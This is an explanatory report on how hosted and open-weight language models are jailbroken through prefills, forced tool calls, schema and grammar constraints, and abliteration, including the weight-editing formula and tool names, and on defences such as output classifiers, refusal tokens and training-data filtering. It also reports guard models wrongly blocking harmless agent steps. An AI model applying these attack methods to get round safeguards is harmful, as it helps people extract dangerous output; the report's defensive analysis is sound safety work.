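### Forced tool calls and reasoning

Anthropic restricted forced tool calls later than prefills, and some current models still accept them. The table shows the rules in December 2026.

| Claude models | Prefill | Forced tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Accepted with thinking off | Accepted with thinking off |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5, Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Accepted, but the model skips thinking |
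| Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | Rejected | Rejected |

In July 2026, Anthropic's tool guide stated that any request combining thinking with a forced tool call would fail, and that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, rejected all forced calls. The current version says the combination fails only when the request sets a thinking budget manually. On newer models that accept forced calls, the request succeeds, but the response starts with the call and contains no thinking.

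Forcing Haiku 5.5 to call a tool prevents it from reasoning first, which could make a harmful call more likely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills much better when it could reason first. However, the caller has less control over a forced call than over a prefill, because Anthropic's software writes the opening of the call and the caller chooses only which tool it names.

Anthropic's largest models now reject forced calls, and the need to think does not explain why. Thinking is always on in both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, yet Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that Fable 5 accepts forced calls and Fable 5.1 does not. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* announces the same change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without giving a reason.

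The replacement lets the model choose whether to call a tool. In an example from the Fable 5.1 guide, an application uses a tool called record_summary to summarise a one-line message about a rescheduled meeting. The old request forces the model to call the tool, while the new one asks for the call in the user's message and marks the tool as "strict", so that the arguments must match the schema if the model calls it. The model can also answer in prose, so it can refuse. Giving the model that choice made Wu and colleagues' attack far less successful.

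For applications that can't continue without the call, Anthropic suggests adding a system message after the user's latest message, telling Claude that the call is required and that its response must begin with it. This is a strong instruction, but the software does not enforce it. The ban on forced calls also applies to Anthropic's batch service.

OpenAI documents a different limit on combining tools with reasoning. One of the main hazards listed in OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* is using function tools through the Chat Completions interface without setting reasoning to "none". The warning applies to function tools in general, so it doesn't show whether forcing a call adds a further restriction.

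### What schemas still allow

Current Claude models no longer accept prefill, but a caller can still dictate part of their output with a schema. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, a schema can include fields with only one permitted value, which schema attacks use to insert text. The model writes the required fields first, in the order the schema lists them, so the caller can place fixed text at or near the start of the reply. Schema attacks may still fail against these models, which have other defences.

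Anthropic's schemas can't be recursive, meaning that a rule can't refer to itself. Programming languages depend on recursive rules because expressions can contain other expressions, to any depth. A caller therefore can't use these schemas to impose the complete Python grammar that Zhang, Lu and Li imposed through OpenAI and Fireworks in their CodeSpear tests.

Anthropic also rejects schemas that use the standard minimum-length setting for text, which would stop a model from ending a field early. The guide does not describe either limit as a security measure.

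Two other details of Anthropic's service make the model less likely to miss a harmful request in a schema. The API adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the model has information about the schema before it writes anything. The schema also doesn't constrain the model's thinking, so a model that thinks first can recognise the problem in ordinary prose, although it then needs a way to refuse.

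### How a refusal reaches the caller

Anthropic's API can return a refusal even when the request specifies a schema. The response has a success code, like a normal answer, but its stop reason is "refusal". Anthropic warns that the response may not match the schema, because the refusal takes precedence. Applications can check the stop reason to tell a refusal from a malformed answer.

It is less clear what can refuse in this way. The structured outputs guide attributes the refusal to Claude, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes refusals by safety classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful content. A classifier can stop a response under any schema, since constrained decoding affects only the tokens that the main model writes. If only classifiers can trigger this stop reason, then when they miss a request, the main model can refuse only if the schema leaves room for it.

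When a classifier on a newer model refuses a request, the refusal includes the policy area. Anthropic lists five policy areas for Sonnet 5.5: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Its list of models with these classifiers includes Fable 5, Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 and several others, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so the two older models that still accept prefills also seem to lack these classifiers.

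Anthropic offers an optional setting, still in beta, that automatically sends some refused requests to another model. Requests that Sonnet 5.5 refuses as cyber harm or as help with competing AI models go to Sonnet 5, which refuses in fewer categories, but requests refused for biological harm do not. The setting helps customers when the classifier misjudges a harmless request, but it also means that the safety of a request can depend on two models.

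OpenAI's separate field for refusals did not stop the schema attack on GPT-4o. Such a field lets a model refuse even when the schema leaves no room for a refusal, but it has no effect when neither the model nor a filter recognises that the request should be refused.

### The same model on different hosts

Claude Opus 4.7 accepts output schemas on Google's cloud but apparently not on Amazon's. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists it as supported. Anthropic says that on Amazon Bedrock, schemas work only through an older connection to the service, and only for Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models. Rules can also differ between customers of one host. According to Anthropic, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can use schemas with Opus 5.5 but not with Fable 5.2.

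Cloud providers can keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic no longer offers Claude Sonnet 4 through its own API, but the model remains available on Google's and Amazon's clouds, according to the Sonnet 5.5 guide. When Do tested Sonnet 4 through Google in 2026, the service accepted prefills, but it rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own error message.

A host can also be stricter than the developer of an open-weight model. Amazon, for example, rejected prefills to DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B. The published tests cover only these two models, but Do describes Amazon's whole service as blocking prefills.

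At least two hosts, Anthropic and AWS, use the same stop reason to tell an application that the model refused. AWS's documentation shows an example from Claude Fable 5 in which the response has no content but includes the category "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation.

Software that works with one model can fail with another that has different rules for requests. In *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that ordinary chat worked with Claude but creating a file produced the prefill error, and that the same task succeeded after switching to Gemini. The user inferred from the error log that the software ended its request with an assistant message, which Gemini accepted and Claude did not.

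## Which controls should a hosted provider restrict?

A hosted provider should restrict prefills most tightly, followed by forced tool calls, code grammars and long fixed strings in schemas. It should leave ordinary output schemas open to everyone. It should also screen finished outputs, because that check applies no matter how the caller got the model to comply. None of these measures is enough alone, since every screen misses some harmful output and an attacker who loses one control can often use another.

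### Four tests for each control

When deciding whether to restrict a control, a provider can consider how much it increases compliance with harmful requests, what honest developers would lose without it, whether a safer substitute exists, and whether the provider can detect misuse.

Most experiments compare an attack with a direct request. A provider also needs to know what an attacker could still do after losing the control. If an attack that uses the control succeeds at rate a, and the best remaining attack succeeds at rate b, removing the control lowers the attacker's best success rate by

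max(a − b, 0)

| Control and model | With the control (a) | Best other attack tested (b) | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.6% | 100% | 0 points | Struppek and colleagues |
| Forced call, GPT-4o | 98% | 92% | 6 points | Wu and colleagues |
| Forced call, Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 52% | 48 points | Wu and colleagues |
| Python grammar, five API models | 67.4% | 40.0% | 27 points | Zhang, Lu and Li |
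| Schema, GPT-4o, no screening | 99.8% | 96.0% | 4 points | Zhang and colleagues |
| Schema, GPT-4o, with screening | 75.8% | 26.0% | 50 points | Zhang and colleagues |

The true reductions may be smaller, because b covers only the attacks that each team tried. Restricting format controls matters most to a provider that already stops most jailbreak prompts, as the last two rows show. With no screening, an attack that disguised the request in the prompt succeeded almost as often as the schema attack. Screening the prompt cut the disguised attack's success rate to 26.0%, but screening both the prompt and the schema left the schema attack's at 75.8%.

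The table below applies the other three tests.

| Control | Honest uses | Safer substitute | Can the provider detect misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Fixing the format, resuming a reply, safety testing | A schema for the format; a quotation of the interrupted reply | Often not from the prefill, which may contain nothing harmful |
| Forced tool call | Programs that can't use a prose answer | A call that the model may decline | Yes, if the filter reads function definitions and arguments |
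| Fixed text in a schema | Labels and lists of choices | Short strings | Usually, if the text is openly harmful |
| Code grammar | Code in specialised or in-house languages | Free generation, followed by a syntax check and a retry | Not from the grammar, but the message may reveal it |

### Rejecting text written in the model's name

The simplest way for a provider to block prefills is to reject any request that ends with an assistant message. The evidence for doing so is strong, since a single short prefill overcame nearly all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. Screening prefills for harmful content would be a poor alternative, because some of the most effective ones imitate a system message or a safety assessment, and a filter may find nothing harmful in them.

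Developers who used prefill to set the output format can use a schema instead, but nothing else resumes an interrupted reply as exactly. Safety researchers lose more if a provider blocks prefills for everyone, because those outside the company can no longer check whether the model would still give harmful help after an opening that agrees to it.

A provider could keep much of the usefulness for formatting by accepting only punctuation, such as an opening brace. An attacker could then no longer start a sentence for the model to finish. Some risk might remain, because asking for JSON halved the probability of refusal in the phi-3.5-moe case study.

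A provider that rejects prefills, which are requests ending in a partial assistant message, still lets callers invent earlier assistant replies. To prevent this, the provider would have to store conversations or sign every reply, as Anthropic does with its models' reasoning. That would break honest applications that shorten old conversations or move them between companies' models. Signing is therefore harder to justify as a general rule than rejecting prefills.

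### Letting the model decline a forced call

Wu and colleagues suggest letting the model decide whether to call a function, which lowered attack success by 54 to 96 percentage points in their tests. They warn that developers might then need more precise prompts to get the calls they want.

A program can often recover from a missing call by asking again. If the model makes a requested call with probability c, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one call in k attempts is

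1 − (1 − c)^k

With c at 0.95, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 99.75%. An attacker can retry too, so the provider should watch for accounts that keep resending requests the model has declined.

A built-in function for declining would be easier on developers. Whenever a caller forced the model to call a function, the provider would add one that only records a short reason. The model would always return a valid call, and the application would have to recognise only one extra function name. Agarwal and colleagues' agents learned to use a similar refusal tool, but those agents could also choose not to call any tool. It is unknown how often a model would choose such a tool when forced to call one.

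### Warnings to the model

A provider can also add a warning to the request. Wu and colleagues told the model to check whether the function was safe before calling it, and to put an apology in the argument if the function was harmful. They allowed up to five versions of the attack for each request.

| Position of the warning | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
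| No warning | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| End of the user's message | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| End of the function description | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are large reductions for a change that requires no training. Each 0% comes from only 50 requests, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't change the attack after adding the warning. A real attacker writes both the user's message and the function description, and could add text telling the model to ignore the warning. The provider itself would have to insert the warning after the caller's text.

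The warning also relies on the model being able to write an apology in the function's arguments, so it would be much less useful for a function that accepts only numbers or listed values. Wu and colleagues tested it only on harmful requests, so their results don't show how often it would make a model reject a harmless one.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested a similar instruction on newer models that were free to decline. In the system prompt, they told the model to verify that each action was authorised, and to explain its refusal if a request seemed to break privacy rules. The table shows the share of rule-breaking runs in which the model made no forbidden call.

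| Model | Neutral prompt | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% |

All six models improved, but five of them still made forbidden calls in more than a quarter of runs. The two experiments measure different things, so they don't show that newer models respond less to warnings. The results suggest that a provider should add a warning, since it takes little effort, but keep its other restrictions.

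### A refusal that no schema can exclude

Some APIs already have a way to report a refusal outside the caller's schema. The model also needs a way to trigger that refusal while constrained decoding is running. Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a refusal token that the decoding software would never mask. If A is the set of tokens that the schema permits and r is the refusal token, its probability after masking would be

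p′(r) = p(r) / [p(r) + Σⱼ∈A p(j)]

In the earlier example with a code-only grammar, the model refused in prose with probability 0.95 and wrote a program with probability 0.05. Suppose training moves 0.01 of the refusal probability to the reserved token. Once the software masks the prose, the token's probability is 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17%. If training moves the full 0.95, the model refuses as often as it would without the grammar.

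The same rescaling could cause false refusals. When the schema forbids nearly all of the model's likely next tokens, a tiny probability for the refusal token could become large. Even without that effect, a one-in-a-million chance of a false refusal at each token adds up to about 0.1% over 1,000 tokens. A provider could reduce the risk by allowing the refusal token only at certain points, such as the start of each field.

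The token would address exclusion but not conditioning, because a model that has just written a harmful opening may continue even if it can refuse. GPT-4o's separate refusal channel, for example, did not stop the schema attack. Zhang and colleagues propose the token but do not test it, and a model would need training to use it partway through an answer.

They also suggest tracking which tokens the caller fixed and which the model chose. This could help an output filter distinguish between text that an attacker forced into a reply and a researcher's record of a harmful answer.

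### Screening and limiting schemas

Screening works well when a schema states the harmful request openly. On AdvBench, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.7% of such schemas, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 90.2%, and GPT-4o flagged all of them. Screening was less effective on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm. After Llama Guard screened the schemas, 16.6% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded.

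Screening the prompt and schema together was much less effective against the variant that splits the request between them. With GPT-4o as the screener, 24.2% of these attacks were flagged and 75.8% succeeded. Llama Guard flagged 28.6%, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 0.2%. A provider that tests its screen only on openly harmful schemas could greatly overestimate its protection.

A limit on the length of each fixed string would also block many openly stated requests. Most legitimate schemas need only short labels, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit". A limit on the total amount of text would be more disruptive, because a shop might need to list thousands of product names. Neither limit would reliably stop a divided request.

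Screening can also block honest callers. A company that sorts reports of online abuse, for example, might use a schema with labels such as "self-harm" and "bomb threat", which a guard model could mistake for a harmful request. Before blocking schemas automatically, a provider should measure how often this happens on its customers' real schemas.

### Approved grammars and vetted customers

A provider could publish a list of approved grammars and reject all others. This would not stop the CodeSpear attack, since the standard Python grammar that Zhang, Lu and Li used would probably be among the first approved.

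An approved list would still prevent attackers from removing a model's safe outputs. GPT-5's harmful output rose further when the grammar also forbade its usual empty program. On one test set, a list containing only the standard grammar would have prevented 14.8 points of the 38.2-point rise, or about 39%. For GPT-5 mini, it would have prevented about 29%.

That partial protection would slow down a developer with an in-house language, who would have to wait for approval of each new version. The developer could instead let the model write without format constraints, check the syntax and ask for corrections. This should work well for Python, which is common in training data, but less well for a language that is absent from it.

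Limiting access to vetted customers is a more flexible option. Microsoft's Foundry service already lets only approved customers turn off certain content filters. A provider could similarly offer prefills and code grammars to safety researchers and companies with a specific need. However, small developers and independent researchers may struggle to get approval. Attackers can also steal an approved account, so the provider would still need to monitor how these accounts are used.

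### Screening the finished output

Every successful attack in the earlier sections ends with harmful content in the output, whether in prose, a schema field, a tool argument or a program. A check on that output does not depend on which control the caller used. If an attack produces harmful output with probability a, and the screen catches a share d of it, the attack's success rate falls to

a × (1 − d)

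A screen that catches 90% of harmful outputs would reduce an attack's success rate from 99% to about 10%. The detection rate varies with the screen and may vary with the form of the output. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared moderation systems on 100 harmful exchanges in each category. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Qwen3Guard's strict setting detected 100%, OpenAI's moderation model 88.0% and Llama Guard 4 77.4%.

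An output may look harmless to a classifier that doesn't also read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Some spread a harmful question across a program, and others gave dangerous chemicals innocent names. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the conversation and the reply together while the model is writing. They found that a divided request often becomes detectable once the model starts reassembling it.

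This makes an exchange classifier a promising defence against divided schema attacks, but the experiments did not test such attacks. Participants looked for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight weapons-related questions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four, so finding only two could be luck. Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions also took longer to find, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The four against the older system took an average of 27 hours each, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

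Running the new classifier on every exchange took about 50% more computing than the older system. The final version therefore checks each exchange with a simple classifier that reuses the model's internal activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds roughly 1% to computing, down from 23.7% for the first generation, and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, down from 0.38%. In 198,000 attempts against this version, participants found one serious vulnerability.

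Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many honest users, because harmful requests are rare. If a share h of requests is harmful, and the screen wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

d × h / [d × h + f × (1 − h)]

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the screen catches 90% of them. Out of ten million requests, it would block 900 harmful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would also block about 5,000 harmless ones, so only 15% of the blocked requests would be harmful. At a rate of 0.38%, it would block about 38,000 harmless requests, and the harmful share would fall to 2%.

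Delay is a bigger problem for chat than for structured output. Chat users expect to see the first words immediately, so the service feels slow if the provider waits for the whole reply before checking it. If the provider checks during generation instead, some harmful text may get through before it stops the reply. An application usually can't use a JSON object or function call until the model has finished writing it, so holding the output for a check adds only the time of the check.

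### Checking tool calls

Screening tool calls means checking for both harmful text in arguments and arguments that are harmless as text but cause harmful actions. An ordinary output filter might catch harmful text if it reads arguments, but Google's filter apparently did not when Wu and colleagues tested Gemini.

Commercial scanning services still have gaps. Microsoft offers a preview feature that scans tool calls by agents built in its agent service, but not calls that a model returns directly. An agent whose settings omit this scan can pass harmful content to a tool unscanned, even if the underlying model has stricter settings. agentgateway, a program that sits between applications and models, can send requests to Amazon's filter, but by default it includes the results of earlier tool calls and omits their arguments.

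AWS says its filter checks prompts and model responses, and that developers need further checks where an agent uses tools. One version of the filter also checks comments, names and text strings in code. This could help against harmful wording when a grammar restricts the output to code, but a program can do damage without any harmful wording.

Guard models for agents are meant to judge the action itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested whether the guards' verdicts depend on how an agent writes a call. They took 1,938 steps from two agent test sets and rewrote each tool call as Python code and as a shell command (text typed into a terminal). A program then converted every rewritten call back and confirmed that the tool and its arguments had not changed, so a consistent guard should have given the same verdict each time.

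The table shows how many harmless steps the guards wrongly blocked on the larger test set when given ordinary JSON calls, and how much that number changed with shell commands.

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, JSON | Change with shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
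| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |

The first five are specialised guards, and the results for all but StepGuard changed sharply. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless steps just because they looked different. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole plans or sequences of actions, so the test suited them less well. The two general-purpose models, Gemini and Claude, were much steadier, but even with JSON, Gemini blocked 17% of the harmless steps in the other test set and Claude blocked 28%.

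Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a 40-line program that restores the original JSON before it reaches the guard, which removes the effect for the calls they rewrote. The program would not work for arbitrary code. A provider should test its guard on the formats its customers use, because a guard that scores well on JSON calls may do worse on code.

Checks that use simple rules are faster and more predictable than checks that ask another language model, which add that model's response time to every call. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), checking each tool call took a median of 67.6 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent starting and communicating with the checking program. That adds about 3.4 seconds to a task with 50 calls.

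Rules also produce false alarms. The rules in Cartagena and Teixeira's benchmark flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these flags were justified. For example, when asked to check one harmless setting, DeepSeek found it and then requested the entire configuration file, which contained secrets.

### The case against restriction

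Format controls make software more reliable. If a model without them breaks the required format once in 100 calls, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 40% chance of at least one error. Retrying once after each error lowers the chance of an uncorrected error to about 0.5%, but adds code, cost and delay. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the schema attacks, recommend defences that keep structured output available for legitimate use.

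Safety research also needs these controls. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to constrain their judge model to stop it from refusing to grade replies, and a universal refusal token would let it refuse again. Researchers who test for weaknesses need prefills and forced calls for the same reason that attackers want them. This is a strong argument for vetted access over a complete ban.

Another objection is that attackers will switch methods. A caller who can't use a prefill may still get harmful output with a schema, because both let the caller put words into the reply. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary jailbreak prompts worked as well as a prefill. These alternatives are a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, and a provider that can't stop simple jailbreak prompts should work on those first. The objection is weaker for a provider with good screening, because schema attacks succeeded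 far more often than disguised prompts against such screening.

### Ranking the controls

The ranking lists the controls from most to least in need of restriction, assuming that the provider also screens finished outputs.

1. Prefill: reject it by default and allow it for vetted researchers. One short, reusable opening can defeat almost all of a model's refusals, screening the opening may reveal nothing, and schemas already cover its most common honest use.

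2. Forced tool calls: keep the setting, but let the model decline. This greatly reduced success in the only direct test, and honest developers would just have to handle one more kind of response. Forced calls rank below prefills because that test used models from 2024 and the effect was smaller on tasks with several steps.

3. Code grammars: limit grammars for general-purpose programming languages to vetted customers until models have a refusal token that works. An approved list would leave most of the risk in place. Grammars rank below forced calls because the harmful request usually remains visible in the message, and because developers with unusual languages have no equally good substitute.

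4. Fixed text in schemas: limit the length of each string and screen the text. It can raise harmful compliance as much as a prefill, but openly harmful text is easier to detect, and a ban would break the lists of choices that many applications need.

5. Ordinary output schemas: leave them open. In Cisco's test, function calling without an attacker's schema barely raised the rate of harmful replies. Developers also need schemas to replace prefills, so restricting them would make the first rule much harder to follow.

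## What changes when the weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model controls every token it writes, so no interface rule can stop them from using a prefill or a grammar. They can also edit the weights so the model rarely refuses, or download a copy that someone else has edited. Training a model to resist prefills therefore protects company-hosted copies much more than copies people run themselves. To limit local misuse, a developer has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or keep the weights private.

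### Running a model yourself

A hosted provider can reject a prefill because every request passes through its servers, but nobody can block a prefill when a user runs the model on their own computer. Grammars are just as hard to block. Zhang, Lu and Li point out that vLLM and SGLang, two of the main programs for running models, have constrained decoding built in.

Filters offer no protection either. A developer can publish a guard model alongside the main one, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such safeguards trivial for users to disable. The reserved refusal token proposed for hosted services is also trivial to disable, since a local user can change the software to block it.

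The hardware to run smaller models is affordable. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b needs 16 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80 GB graphics processor. But a model with three trillion parameters would take up about 1,600 GB, or at least twenty such processors, even with the compression that OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss (4.25 bits per parameter). Most people who use a model that large will rely on a company to run it.

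### Companies that host open-weight models

A company that hosts an open-weight model can restrict format controls just as the developer of a closed model can. It can also add filters, limit the number of requests, monitor use and close accounts. The host makes these decisions, usually without any say from the model's developer. For instance, Amazon rejected prefills for DeepSeek-R1, while Fireworks accepted grammars for gpt-oss-120b.

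Some companies sell access to models that rarely or never refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice.ai, which paid the creator of a well-known family of uncensored models to make one for its service. Venice.ai reports that this model refuses 2.2% of the time. It also sells access to a version of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 Flash that was edited to remove refusals. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a start-up called Abliteration released an edited version of a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 for tasks such as offensive hacking. The company keeps some limits, such as a block on text about child sexual abuse.

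A developer therefore can't rely on hosts to block prefills. Resistance trained into the weights works on every host that runs the original model, including those that accept prefills.

### How abliteration works

Abliteration uses the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's activations that tends to be stronger for harmful requests. The attacker runs the model on some harmful and some harmless requests, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the refusal direction r. The attacker then replaces each weight matrix W that adds to the model's internal state with

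W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix. Whatever the input, the output of W′ has no component along r. For example, if W would have produced (3, 4) and r points along the second axis, W′ produces (3, 0). The edit needs no training, and the result is an ordinary model that anyone can copy.

Uncensoring a model used to require some knowledge of how models work inside. In late 2025, a free program called Heretic reduced it to a single command. 10a Labs found that uploads of new uncensored models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Heretic produced just over half of the new models, which accounts for most of the increase.

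### Prefilling compared with abliteration

Struppek and colleagues compared the two attacks on three models. They sent each ClearHarm request five times to an abliterated copy of each model, without a prefill. The table shows the results beside those for prefills on the original models.

| Model | Abliterated copy | Best prefill strategy | Any of 23 prefill strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | About 32% | 75% |
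| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | Over 90% | Close to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | Over 90% | At least 99% |

Abliteration succeeds about as often as an attacker who can use every prefill, but that attacker makes 115 attempts per request, while the abliterated copies had only five. The best single prefill strategy is a fairer comparison because it also had five attempts. Its success rate is similar to abliteration's on two of the models, but abliteration is more than twice as successful on Qwen3-Next Thinking, where only a prefill tailored to that model matched it.

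Struppek and colleagues also compared the quality of the answers. For each request, they took the highest-scoring answer from each method, preferring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 judge which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. They showed it each pair in both orders in case it favoured the first answer.

For gpt-oss-120b, the prefilled answer was preferred 86.9% of the time. For the Qwen3-Next models, the abliterated copy's answer was preferred 85.8% of the time for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. Tailored prefills raised the rate at which the prefilled answer was preferred for Thinking from about 8% to 28.5%.

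Choosing the best answer probably favoured prefilling, which had many more answers to choose from. This bias could explain part of the result for gpt-oss. It also makes the Qwen results more convincing, because abliteration won despite it. But all the verdicts came from one AI judge, which may rate long answers more highly.

Abliteration has a much larger lead in a second comparison. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of it trained to resist malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. One defence, TAR, simulates such attacks during training. The other, SEAM, is designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. These are the success rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests.

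| Version | Direct request | Generic prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The comparison favors abliteration. The only prefill tested was a generic agreement, one of the weakest types in the FAR.AI study, while abliteration counted as successful on a request if any of 96 combinations of layer and strength worked. Someone who publishes an edited model must choose one combination. When Kuo and colleagues chose one using separate requests, it succeeded on 58% of requests against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

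TAR's result is encouraging because TAR wasn't designed to stop abliteration. But the defences generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions, so part of the apparent safety may come from poorer answers.

### Is resistance to prefills still worth having?

The main argument against bothering with these attacks when the weights are public is that one person can edit a model and share it with everyone else. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face. Other users had repackaged these models an average of 2.4 times each, in compressed formats that run on home computers. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account of one of the most active repackagers, but copies of that account's models still circulate. The counts are estimates, because a language model classified the entries and nobody checked its accuracy against human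 labels.

Many people seem to use uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that 11,598 of them were downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, or about 180 million times in total, though one person can download many models many times.

If prefills stopped working, a local attacker could switch to an abliterated copy. In the FAR.AI comparison, that switch would lower the attack success rate by at most about eight percentage points on any of the three models.

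However, an edited copy has to exist, and the attacker has to find it and be able to run it. The wait for an edited copy can be short. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Abliteration released its edited version by the end of that month. Edited models also don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of them. About 41% of the entries 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models.

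Protecting hosted copies is the stronger reason to train against prefills. A customer of an ordinary host can't edit the weights, so a prefill may be the easiest attack available. The training also makes local attackers work harder, but that matters less now that they can edit the weights with one command.

A developer can also train against both attacks at once, as INSEP does. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP cut the average harm score after an attack with Heretic from 0.847 to 0.171. But Brugere and colleagues did not test it against harmful fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Such training can make a published model harder to attack, but not permanently safe. The same limit presumably applies to CodeShield, whose harmless programs are also learned behaviour.

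### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A prefill or an edit to the weights can stop a model from refusing, but neither can supply facts the model never learned. This is the argument for removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

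The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a well-funded attacker could go much further than this test.

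Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models were able to use it. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. An attacker who already has the right passage needs the model less, though the model could still help explain or apply the information.

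Some subjects are harder to filter out of training data than others. Casper and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to attack computer systems overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend them. A developer who wants a good coding model can't easily filter out what CodeSpear exploits. Results also depend on how the developer filters. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology material from the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. FAR.AI's prefills also drew apparently harmful answers about weapons from gpt-oss.

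A newer method uses the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting text on the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before its predictions were as good as an unfiltered model's.

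| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The growing advantage is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training tokens. The filtered models here also recovered after far less fine-tuning than those in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The two studies measure different things, which may explain the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning enough facts to answer hard questions. Results from these small models cannot establish whether suppression would protect a leading one.

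### What developers test before release

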